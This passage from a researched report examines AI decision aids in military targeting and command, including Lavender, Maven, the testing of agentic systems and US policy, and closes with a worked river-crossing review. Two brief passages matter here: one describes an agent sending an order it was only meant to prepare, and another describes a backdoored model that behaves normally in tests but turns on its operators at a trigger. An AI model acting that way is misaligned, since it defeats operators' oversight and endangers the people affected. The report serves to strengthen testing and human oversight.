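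Stronger evidence shows that Patriot crews lacked information about the system's limits. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft and missiles. The Army didn't pass this on in its operator training, tactics or standing procedures. The Tornado's crew died partly because the people who knew where the system failed were in different organisations from those who had to decide whether to fire.

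### Lavender and Gospel

Similar questions arose in Gaza, where Israel used AI systems to propose large numbers of targets. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had at one point used Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

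The Israeli military denied this. It said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, drawing on later reporting, think the account that decisions were made in seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. They mention this only in a footnote, and neither side has released records that would settle the matter.

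The two accounts suggest different failures. If officers approved names in 20 seconds because a computer had produced them, that could be automation bias. If commanders knew the error rate and decided it was low enough, the officers weren't misled about the machine. Teaching them to be more sceptical would then do little, and the people to question would be those who set the standard.

A short check can also miss most errors even when the officer is unbiased. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, 10 of whom are women. An officer who confirms only that each target is a man needs five and a half hours to check the list and removes the 10 women. That leaves 90 mistakes among 990 names, so the error rate falls only from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent. Spending longer on the same photographs or intercepts wouldn't help much unless they contained evidence of whether a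 man was a militant.

The names added last to a list can also have a much higher error rate than the list's average. In another invented example, a system with a strict threshold marks 5,000 people and is wrong about 5 per cent of them, or 250. Commanders who want more targets lower the threshold, and the system now marks 20,000 people and is wrong about 15 per cent of them, or 3,000. The 15,000 added names include 2,750 of those mistakes, an error rate of more than 18 per cent. An officer who relied on the 15 per cent average when reviewing one of these names would underestimate the chance of a mistake, and one who relied on the old 5 per cent figure would underestimate it far more.

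### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision and other machine learning to help US forces find targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If the two groups handled similar numbers of targets, people did about a hundredth as much work on each target with Maven. Eliminating tasks such as copying coordinates between computers would be harmless, but the reduction would be dangerous if the lost work included people noticing that something was wrong.

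In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, write that information reached senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days, and that such systems were key to hitting thousands of targets in a short time. This is reasonable evidence that Maven sped up the campaign, but it doesn't show how many targets Maven proposed, how many of those were wrong, or how often officers rejected them.

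During the campaign, a deadly strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) connects the strike with the wider debate about AI and quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who thought it exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Neither this outsider's interpretation nor the American use of Maven in the same campaign establishes that an AI system chose the school or that an operator relied on one.

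To show that AI played a part, investigators would have to find out how the building first became a target, what the data about it were, how old those data were, and whether anyone checked them against another source. A strike based on an old entry in a database could happen with or without AI. Maven might still have made the problem worse by moving the entry to a commander before anyone had looked at a recent image, or it might have played no part. Fogarty's team could separate the machine's errors from the crew's because the Vincennes had recorded both the data and the operators' actions. Without similar records from Minab, it is hard to test whether AI caused the strike.

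At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Review becomes difficult when there are too many files. A commander can spend 20 minutes reading a file whether it took two days or two minutes to arrive, but reviewing 1,000 targets at that rate takes about 333 hours, which would occupy 42 people for eight hours. A headquarters that wants to strike all the targets in a day must find those people or shorten the review. Otherwise, it must leave some targets for later.

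However, operators don't always need more time. The air-defence officer on the Vincennes could have seen the correct altitude with one look at his console. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado would probably have gained from waiting, but they also lacked full voice and data links to other units. A wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. For a proposed strike on a building, the operator may similarly need a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the area.

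As late as November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) listed questions for lawmakers to ask the Defense Department about its use of AI in targeting and its protections against civilian harm.

### Systems now entering headquarters

NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version of Maven had reached full operational capability, meaning that the alliance considers it complete and ready for its intended use. Some 550 people used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre to follow the situation and speed up decisions, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). These facts show adoption, but a headquarters would also want to know how often the exercises contained a false report and how many of the 550 caught it.

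A system like Maven can affect even a plan that the staff draws up itself, because the staff will not plan for an enemy unit that is missing from Maven's picture of the battlefield.

In June 2026, the United States launched Agent Network, which the Pentagon's January AI strategy describes as a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The F/A-18 case suggests one way such agents could go wrong. An officer might ask an agent to get a convoy ready, meaning that it should prepare the order, and the agent might send the order because it has permission to do so. The officer would need to know what the agent is allowed to do as well as how good its plans are.

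*Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported in September that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reported an expert's view that the US Air Force must build trust in AI. It also reported a warning that the military needs a way to deal with fast, reckless enemy agents that may operate with less oversight.

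Comfort is an odd goal after Patriot, whose crews trusted their system but did not know the conditions in which it made mistakes. The training that Tucker describes could teach operators this if it included those conditions. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board wanted confusing scenarios with surprises that crews had not been briefed on.

The argument about enemy speed is stronger for some decisions than for others. A crew under missile attack has no time to confer, which is why Patriot has an automatic mode. A staff choosing where to attack in three days can usually wait an hour for someone to check a bridge, even if the enemy's AI agents produce plans in seconds.

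### The decisions that left no record

None of these cases shows how often the systems were right. Investigators study disasters, so their reports will describe many system errors even if a system almost never makes one. Patriot is unusual because there are also counts of the enemy missiles it engaged and the friendly flights it did not engage. Public estimates of Lavender's errors are disputed, and there are almost none for Maven.

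Good decisions are even less likely to be recorded. The captain of the Sides judged Flight 655 correctly, but his reasoning is on record only because another ship shot it down. If the Vincennes had held its fire, nobody would have found out that its crew had spent several minutes tracking an airliner as a fighter. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot crews coming close to firing on friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. Because nobody had died, these incidents were not fully investigated, though a full investigation might have prevented the losses of 2003.

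Rejected advice is even harder to recover, so accident files will make automation bias look more common than algorithm aversion, regardless of which is more common in practice. Experiments can count both errors, but they involve simpler tasks and lower stakes.

Armed forces could learn much more from ordinary use. A headquarters could keep every proposal, including those it rejected, and have a separate team check 100 chosen at random. If five were wrong, the error rate across all the proposals would probably be between 2 and 11 per cent. That range is wide, but the estimate would cover proposals that never led to an inquiry.

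## What testing, doctrine and rules say about a system's limits

A random sample of an aid's proposals gives its error rate only for the conditions in which a headquarters collected them. If a corps samples 100 plans from exercises in Germany, the result may not hold in a desert, under heavy jamming or after a software update. An operator needs to know the conditions in which the aid has been tested to judge whether the result still applies. Someone must first run those tests, keep the results current and pass them on to operators. Testers found that the Patriot missile system misclassified aircraft, but the Army left this out of its operator training.

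### Why the tested envelope is hard to measure

An operator could learn an aid's limits from test reports, the developer or the unit's own records, but all of these depend on enough trials in each kind of condition. Suppose a headquarters wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of an aid's plans are invalid. It needs 99 valid plans in a row, because an aid that failed 3 per cent of the time would manage that only about one time in twenty (0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Four kinds of terrain, three of weather, three of enemy and three states of the data feeds make 108 combinations, so testing them all to that standard takes 10,692 plans. At 20 minutes a plan, reviewers would need 3,564 hours.

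Testers can save effort by covering every pair of conditions instead of every combination. In this example, 12 well-chosen combinations cover every pair, which reduces the total to 1,188 plans. But these tests may miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as heavy rain, a river and day-old bridge data. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) caution in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that nobody has validated this method for agentic systems.

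Testers can also group together cases that should be tested separately. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, an aid proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals count as "reassign a unit", so a tester who samples one case from that group might test only the harmless move.

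An enemy can also make a clean test record misleading. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, warns that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but works against its operators when a particular trigger appears. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the tampering unless one happened to include the trigger.

### Claim, evidence and argument

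Engineers often set out the grounds for trusting a system in an assurance case. It consists of a claim that must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from what testers observed, and an argument for why this evidence supports the claim about the system in use.

Suppose the claim is that at least 90 per cent of an aid's movement plans for hilly country are feasible when its bridge data is current. The evidence is that 196 of 200 test plans were feasible. The argument is that the tested aid had the same software, memory and data feeds as the one in the headquarters, and that the test area resembles the valley where the division will fight. If a technician then connects a new data feed to the headquarters aid, the argument no longer holds, even though the test results haven't changed, because the two aids now have different feeds.

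Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak point for agentic systems. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. From these they identified eight assumptions that testers make, and agentic systems weaken all eight.

| What testers assume | How an agentic aid can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort its behaviour into classes and sample each one. | It puts together new actions while running. |
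| They know what inputs it will receive. | It decides which sources to query. |
| Its connections to tools and databases stay fixed. | Units add feeds, tools and other agents after the test. |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process. | A small difference early in a run changes every later step. |
| A result stays valid until someone changes the system. | Its memory changes while the version number stays the same. |
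| Its objective stays fixed. | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes. |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole. | Agents pass one another generated text, which no designer specified. |
| An operator can supervise it. | It works faster, and changes more, than the operator can follow. |

The paper's case rests on reasoning about how agents and test methods work, not on tests of agents in military use. Its sources are public documents and a dozen interviews, so a classified programme may already have solved some of these problems. The paper is good evidence of a gap in published methods, but it doesn't show how often agents in headquarters go wrong.

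### Four problems the operator can't see

Richard and colleagues illustrate the assumptions with scenarios in which the output looks normal. Their planning aid works on a campaign over many sessions, so each step builds on earlier ones. Two staffs give it the same problem and inputs and receive different plans, though neither has made a mistake. The aid can also take different amounts of time, which matters when the order is due.

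An operator who receives one plan can't see the other plans the same request might have produced. If an aid recommends a northern route in 70 per cent of runs and a southern one in 30 per cent, two staffs will get different routes 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A record of repeated runs from the same starting point, with the same software, tools and memory, would reveal this variation, but it has to be fairly large. If 6 of 20 runs produce the southern route, the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent.

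Two human staffs would also produce different plans, so variation alone is no reason to reject an aid. It may give the commander a real alternative. But buyers who ignore the variation can easily misjudge what they are buying. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the improvements reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

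In another scenario, the planning aid gives supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three separate agents and merges their answers. Each answer is sound by itself, but they may assume different timelines or troop positions. For example, the supply agent might have fuel arrive at 06:00 for an attack at noon, while the strike agent plans the attack for 04:00. The merged plan may give no sign of the conflict. Officers from the three staff sections would probably have found it by talking to each other, but the aid has replaced those conversations.

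The conflict would show up in a list of the times, unit positions and quantities that each agent assumed, provided that the aid stored the list before merging the answers. Testing each agent more thoroughly wouldn't reveal it. Models used together can behave very differently from each model alone. In a security experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of harmful requests, but an attacker who used them together got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time.

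In the example about memory, an aid keeps a map of ships at sea up to date from one watch to the next, and passes on its own inferences along with the sightings without marking which is which. Suppose radar detected a frigate at 02:00 and the aid has estimated its position ever since. The officer who takes over at 14:00 sees the frigate on the map, with nothing to show that its position is an estimate. If the frigate can travel at 15 knots, it could be up to 180 nautical miles from where radar last detected it.

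The officer needs the source and time of each item to tell sightings from guesses, so the aid must record both when it first stores the item. Richard and colleagues report that systems rarely do this. The South Korean design that draws estimated units in dashed lines would help only if the aid had recorded which units were estimated. Corrections raise the same difficulty. If the frigate turns out to be a tanker, someone can correct the map, but a summary or plan based on the old entry may still contain the mistake.

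The last example is an aid that continually proposes new tasks for units as their condition changes. The aid sets the pace, so officers have the least time to judge each proposal when the fighting is heaviest. Their approval rate may rise because the aid has improved or because approving has become a habit, and they may not know which. Richard and colleagues want units to record each rejection and the reason for it.

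Having a separate team check a random sample would show whether the aid had really improved. Recording how long each proposal was on the screen would help show whether the officers had time to read it.

### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim that an agentic system is safe for command. They think narrower claims are still possible if the methods mature:

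- **A limited role.** Testers show that the aid works for one task in stated conditions. The idea comes from automated driving, where developers specify the weather, roads and speeds that a car can handle. War is harder to specify, not least because the enemy will try to push the aid outside its limits.
- **Sound steps.** Testers check the sources, tools and order of work behind a plan as well as the result. Language models can help to read the logs, but they are fallible judges. In one study, changing an agent's stated reasoning while its actions stayed the same raised the judges' false-positive rate by as much as 90 per cent.
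- **Enforced limits.** Separate software blocks certain actions, such as sending an order that no officer has approved. It works for rules that a programmer can state exactly, which excludes "follow the commander's intent".
- **Measured variation.** Testers establish how much the aid's behaviour normally differs from run to run, so that a unit can notice when it changes.

These claims would need an expiry condition and a named owner. A unit might stop relying on its test results when the aid gains a new data source. It could also keep a frozen copy of the aid as tested and periodically give that copy and the current version the same live problems. If their answers differ by more than the normal variation, the original evidence may no longer apply. Nobody has yet worked out how large a change should trigger a new test, and many of the proposed methods are untried in military command.

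Richard and colleagues don't assess whether people can supervise such systems, and they call this the largest gap in their review. They explain that the methods for studying operators lie outside the documents they reviewed, and that nobody can judge whether an operator relies too much on an aid without first measuring how well the aid performs. The research they cite is still discouraging. In studies of people supervising several vehicles remotely, the time available to step in often mattered more than experience. Until researchers fill this gap, they write, the promise of human oversight rests on "the presence of an operator".

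### Guidance for commanders

CSET's 2025 report on decision aids, written for commanders, sets out three questions to ask about any system, covering its scope (whether everyone understands what it is for), its data (whether they support its conclusions) and the abilities of the person and machine as a team. A flexible aid may fail on scope because it will answer anything. An officer who trusts a tool for summarising reports may ask it what the enemy will do next, and it will produce an answer in the same format. CSET considers some uncertainty about the enemy irreducible, so no amount of testing would bring that question fully within the system's limits.

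Combat data are also scarce, and CSET thinks traditional intelligence methods, which draw on a wider understanding of the context, can be more valuable.

CSET's recommendations give specific people the job of watching these limits:

- Commanders decide when, where and in what context units may use an aid, and units prepare to change its settings as risks change.
- Operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination for their role.
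- Units renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and testers.
- A responsible-AI officer in the unit spreads new information and reports incidents.

The incident records would be more useful with a count of all proposals beside them. A brigade with 12 incidents may be using its aid badly, but it may also be using it ten times as often as a brigade with two, or reporting more honestly. Richard and colleagues' work also exposes a weakness in regular certification. If a unit certifies its aid in January, the aid's memory could be very different by March, so the responsible-AI officer would need the power to call for a new test between scheduled ones.

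Service doctrine is more general. The U.S. Air Force published *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in April 2025. Its announcement, *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*, presents the note as a planning reference that covers both the promise and the risks of AI. According to CDO Magazine's *US Air Force Outlines AI Role in Air Operations in New Doctrine* (2025), the note also points out gaps in existing guidance and collects emerging practices for commanders. Doctrine for a whole air force can teach officers to ask about an aid's limits, but it can't list the limits of the version they are using, because the aid may change several times before the next edition of the doctrine.

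### What the rules cover

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department last revised it in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also makes certain senior officials responsible for overseeing how the department develops, buys, tests and uses such weapons. However, the department has disclosed little about how it applies these rules, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

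Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not aids that recommend targets or rank courses of action. The directive applies to software in a missile that chooses among three targets, but not to similar software that ranks three strikes for an officer, who then orders a pilot to carry out the top one. The usual justification is that the officer still decides, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply that the aid has already determined which options the officer sees.

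Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, a legal review of the aid, and records of its reasoning. The named person and the records would make it much easier to investigate an event like the school strike in Minab. The reasoning records deserve some caution, because a model's written reasons can leave out what influenced it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways partly allow for this by suggesting that suppliers declare how interpretable their systems are.

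CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would cover targeting software that isn't part of any single weapon. It would still leave out a planning aid that recommends the wrong route for a brigade, though that mistake can kill as many soldiers as a bad strike kills civilians. But a rule broad enough to cover every ranked course of action would also apply to a timetable for fuel trucks.

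Aids that the directive excludes are still subject to other rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, holds commanders responsible for lawful use of AI and requires testing of all AI systems that national security agencies adopt. It also forbids suppliers from making material changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This should reduce the risk that an unannounced update makes test results outdated, provided the units that use the system are told about changes.

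The memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and yearly reviews after that. It doesn't require the new edition to cover decision aids. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 edition. Congress may add its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a House Armed Services Committee bill would have the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous systems and military AI, and that a Senate draft would have it study whether AI erodes essential warfighting skills. That study could begin to test Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's warning about command judgement.

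Existing commitments cover planning aids most clearly on training. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative that dozens of states have endorsed, applies to military AI in general but isn't legally binding. Under its training clause, people who use or approve the use of military AI should understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

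The White House memorandum similarly orders a curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of current AI, due in early October 2026. But general knowledge of AI is only part of what the Declaration calls for. An officer could learn, for example, that language models invent facts and still not know that the decision aid in the operations room ignores cloud cover.

### The cost of checking

The White House argues against heavier controls on the grounds that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while competitors deployed theirs. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the administration's national security AI memorandum as a shift from governance first to speed first. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz see less of a break. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at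 the National Security Agency, argues that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Horowitz finds more continuity than change in the policy, but doubts whether people will trust the administration to carry it out.

Both readings are about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI. A commander in battle is concerned instead with how long it takes to check one plan. Testing an aid for six months before deployment delays its arrival but needn't slow any decision once the aid is in use. A rule that officers must carefully review every target at every stage adds time to each operation.

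Checking a plan can do more harm than good if the delay spoils it. Suppose 10 of an aid's 100 plans are bad and an hour's check catches half of them. If spoiling a good plan does as much harm as carrying out a bad one, the check is worthwhile only when the delay spoils fewer than 5 of the 90 good plans, or about 5.6 per cent. If only 3 plans in 100 are bad, the delay must spoil less than about 1.5 per cent of the good ones. The commander could then reasonably skip the check in many urgent cases, but only with good evidence that the figure of 3 in 100 applies to the present terrain, enemy and data. Measuring how the aid performs in different conditions is slow, but it can save time in battle because staff can keep their longest checks for plans outside the tested conditions.

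## A way to judge one proposal, worked through

A staff that saves its longest checks for plans outside the tested conditions still needs to know what to do during a check. The steps below form a review that takes about an hour. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and some steps have much better support than others.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| Write an estimate before opening the proposal | Experiments on simpler decisions |
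| Compare the situation with the tested envelope | Reasoning |
| List facts and assumptions with their source and age | Doctrine (for the list); reasoning (for source and age) |
| Find the assumption that decides the result, and its break-even value | Reasoning |
| Imagine that the plan has failed and explain why | Experiments, mostly with students |
| Ask for the case against the plan and a distinct alternative | Experiments on other tasks (for the opposing case); doctrine (for the alternative) |
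| Rerun the plan with changed inputs | Reasoning |
| Apply the screening criteria | Doctrine |
| Decide, and record why and what would reopen the decision | Doctrine and experience from exercises |

In this invented example, a brigade must get 240 vehicles across a river and hold the far bank. A planning aid recommends a single floating bridge at a site called North because the approach road is wide, trees hide it from the air and the enemy holds the far bank weakly. The aid assumes that 40 vehicles will cross per hour, so the crossing would take six hours. Intelligence officers expect an enemy reserve to arrive eight hours after the crossing begins, so the plan seems to have two hours to spare.

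### Before reading the aid's case

The operations officer spends five minutes on her own estimate before she opens the proposal. She writes that the river is high after three days of rain, that she expects about 30 vehicles an hour, and that she would use two sites. In experiments, people who decided before seeing advice followed it less often when it was wrong, though their decisions were much simpler than a brigade plan.

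Her estimate also helps her choose what to check first. Her figure is 30 and the aid's is 40, so she starts with the crossing rate. If she had written only "risky", that wouldn't have helped her choose. If she had also written 40, the agreement would be weak evidence unless her number came from a different source than the aid's.

Next she compares tonight's conditions with those in which the aid was tested. The aid has a good record on river crossings, but only with slow currents and survey data less than a day old. Tonight the current is fast and the survey is five days old. The plan may still be sound, but she can't rely on the aid's average performance and has to judge the plan on its own evidence.

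### What the plan takes as true

She then lists the plan's main inputs.

| Input | Value in the plan | Source and age | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 240 | Brigade's count, this morning | Fact |
| Bridging | One complete floating bridge | Bridge company, three hours ago | Fact |
| Crossing rate | 40 per hour | Default setting, from a summer exercise 14 months ago | Assumption |
| River | Slow current, firm banks | Survey, five days ago, before the rain | Assumption |
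| Enemy reserve | Arrives after 8 hours | Intelligence estimate, six hours ago | Assumption |

Intelligence analysts call this a key assumptions check. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, describe a CIA paper that used the check on four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each assumption, the analysts weighed the evidence on both sides, noted what they didn't know and worked out what would follow if the assumption were false. They also asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. Asking that here would expose the problem with the rate of 40, which may have been right for a low river in summer.

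Artner and colleagues thought the CIA paper was effective, but they found little or no evidence that particular techniques of this kind correct the errors they are meant to. In two controlled experiments on structured hypothesis testing, a related technique, analysts' accuracy improved markedly in one and hardly changed in the other. The main reasons to make the list are that it takes ten minutes and that people can't check an assumption they haven't noticed.

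Crossing rates, for example, are less certain than they look. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Gap-Crossing Operations* (2008) says that weather, currents, the enemy and the condition of the bridging equipment can significantly change crossing times. Major Bruce Leuthold, an engineer planner, writes in Fort Leonard Wood's *Condition Checks Wet Gap Crossings* that expected construction times and vehicle speeds are "valid for planning purposes only". In one rafting test after heavy rain, sticks clogged a boat's water scoops within minutes, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The U.S. Army's *Lessons Learned for Gap Crossing High MLC Vehicles* says two boats failed to push a heavy raft at the hoped-for speed, and recommends planning for three.

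The aid's plan also departs from a rule of thumb by using only one bridge. *Engineer-Planning Calculations*, an appendix to a 1998 Army manual, states that a brigade requires two bridges or the equivalent in rafts. That isn't enough to reject the plan, but there should be a reason for the departure, and the aid hasn't given one.

### The number that decides the result

The brigade gets across in time if

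crossing rate × hours available ≥ number of vehicles

With 240 vehicles and eight hours, the break-even rate is 240 / 8 = 30 vehicles per hour. At 25 per hour the crossing takes 9.6 hours, and the reserve arrives while 40 vehicles are still on the near bank.

The officer finds the break-even value of each of the other inputs by changing that input and leaving the rest as they are in the plan. She then asks the bridge company and the intelligence section for a plausible range for each. An input can decide the result by itself if its plausible range extends past its break-even value.

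| Input | Value in the plan | Break-even value | Plausible range | Could it sink the plan alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing rate | 40 per hour | 30 per hour | 20–40 | Yes |
| Arrival of the reserve | 8 hours | 6 hours | 7–10 | No |
| Vehicles | 240 | 320 | 230–250 | No |
| Time lost to stoppages | 0 | 2 hours | 0–1.5 | No |

Smaller errors in several assumptions can together use up the two spare hours. If the reserve arrives after seven hours and a broken-down tank blocks the bridge for one, only six hours of crossing time remain, and the brigade must cross at the full 40 vehicles per hour to finish in time.

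The break-even value replaces the vague question of whether the aid's plan is good with one the bridge company's commander can answer, which is whether his crews will manage 30 vehicles an hour tonight. He doubts it and expects about 25. The method works less well for assumptions that no single number captures, such as what the enemy commander intends to do with the reserve once it arrives.

### Trying to make the plan fail

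Break-even analysis covers only the assumptions somebody has listed. A premortem is a way to find others. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the method: the leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone independently spends a few minutes writing down why. Here, three officers write that artillery hit the bridge, that a wreck blocked it, and that the approach road turned to mud. The third reason reveals an assumption nobody had listed, that the road surface would hold. The aid had listed the road's width as an advantage, but nobody had asked what the road was made of.

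The evidence for premortems is weaker than their reputation suggests. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes a 1989 study in which people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. The study didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, but a popular claim based on it says that people become 30 per cent better at identifying the correct ones. In a 2010 experiment that Collins also describes, 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Veinott (2020), who worked on that experiment, notes that few controlled, randomised trials have tested any method of evaluating plans.

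Lowering confidence in a plan is an improvement only if that confidence was too high. People can think of reasons why almost any plan might fail, so a premortem on an aid with an excellent record could lead a staff to reject good plans. The officer should therefore ignore the number of reasons and ask whether any of them could push the rate below 30, as mud on the only approach road could.

Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, taught Army officers a similar method that one person can use alone. The officer imagines that a crystal ball has shown an assessment to be wrong, and explains how that could be. He then imagines that the crystal ball has ruled out this explanation too, and looks for another, and so on. In one class, an officer was certain that the enemy would cross a river at a particular point, and the method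 produced nine ways he could be wrong. For example, the enemy might have no bridging equipment, or might cross by air. Officers then dismiss some explanations as implausible and ask for intelligence on others. For the rest, they change the plan, prepare a fallback or accept the risk.

The researchers compared 29 officers who had 90 minutes of this training with eight who hadn't. Trained officers gave more arguments about each assessment (2.3 on average, against 1.6), and experts rated their arguments 14 per cent higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The clearest result was that 25 per cent of the trained officers' statements had no bearing on whether the assessment was right, compared with 39 per cent of the others'. The test overstates the strength of this evidence because it treated every statement as independent, although each officer wrote several. The two groups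 also came from different bases. The training didn't reduce officers' confidence, which offers some reassurance to commanders who fear it would make them hesitate.

Red teaming assigns someone outside the planning group to question the plan. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, defines it as systematically challenging plans to expose biases, blind spots and weak assumptions. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* uses the term more broadly, to include playing the enemy. Gerber keeps red teaming separate from war-gaming, and the distinction matters for the river crossing. If the war game's rules let 40 vehicles cross per hour, the brigade will be over in six hours unless the enemy player attacks the bridge, so only someone who questions the rules will find an error in that rate.

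Gerber served on US Central Command's red team in 2012–13. The team warned that Afghan forces might not be able to hold off the Taliban, and that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, might last longer than planners assumed. Both warnings proved right. Planners acknowledged them at the time, but had no process for turning them into contingency plans. These cases show that a correct objection can achieve nothing if no one has to respond to it, though two successes that a former member remembers don't show how often the team was wrong.

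The Army closed its red-team school in 2021. *Maximize Your Returns* uses doctrine, case studies and interviews, but not trials, to argue for trained red-team members in divisions, brigades and battalions. A brigade without one can ask an officer who didn't work on the plan to challenge it. That officer should look for evidence and not just play devil's advocate, since Artner and colleagues cite studies in which a devil's advocate made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

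The operations officer also asks the aid for the strongest case against North and for a distinct alternative. Opposing arguments helped people judge in experiments, though the experiments used questions whose answers were in a text. If she asked only for another option, the aid might propose the same bridge 500 metres downstream, so she asks for a plan that still works if the bridge carries only 25 vehicles an hour. The aid proposes the bridge at North plus rafts at a second site, South. The rafts would carry 10 vehicles an hour after three hours' preparation, so the two sites could move 25 × 8 + 10 × 5 = 250 vehicles in eight hours. That is ten more than the brigade needs, but it would have to divide its air defence between the two sites.

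### Running it again

The officer now reruns the original plan with changed inputs. She first changes only the river, from low to flooded, and the aid still gives a crossing rate of 40 vehicles an hour. The rate evidently doesn't depend on the river, which she wouldn't have learned by arguing about the wide road.

She then sets the rate by hand and adds her own variation, in which the 160 combat vehicles cross first while the 80 carrying supplies and spare parts wait under the trees.

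| Conditions | All 240 across | First 160 across |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per hour | 6.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 30 per hour | 8.0 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 25 per hour | 9.6 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 25 per hour, with a one-hour stoppage | 10.6 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 20 per hour | 12.0 hours | 8.0 hours |

The aid's plan fails at the rate the bridge company expects. With the new crossing order, the fighting vehicles get across just in time even at 20 an hour, the lowest plausible rate. Army engineers do much the same by hand. *Engineer-Planning Calculations* has them try different crossing orders until units reach the far shore when the plan requires.

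She can do all these sums on paper, and should do at least one that way, because a rerun by the aid repeats any errors in its model. A rerun can still show whether the recommendation changes. If the aid recommends North just as strongly at 20 vehicles an hour, crossing time had little effect on its recommendation.

### The decision and the record

At 25 vehicles an hour, the original plan isn't feasible. It is also incomplete because it doesn't cover clearing a damaged vehicle off the only bridge. Leuthold wants recovery vehicles near the front of the column for this purpose. The changed version passes the Army's screen if the commander believes that 160 vehicles can hold the far bank until the rest arrive, which is a tactical judgement he can't settle by arithmetic.

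He decides to change the plan rather than reject it. The covered approach and the weak enemy are real advantages, and a new plan would take hours. The officer records the decision:

> The aid proposed one bridge at North, with 240 vehicles across in 6 hours. We kept the site but changed the crossing order. The aid's rate of 40 vehicles per hour comes from a summer exercise and doesn't account for the river. The bridge company expects 25 per hour. That is too slow to get everything across in time, which takes 30, but enough for the fighting vehicles, which need 20, so they go first. Engineers will prepare rafts at South as a fallback. We will review this decision if fewer than 40 vehicles are across after two hours, if the bridge closes for more than an hour, or if the reserve moves early.

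Gerber wants planners to document why they set a red team's findings aside, as American intelligence analysts must do with alternative explanations.

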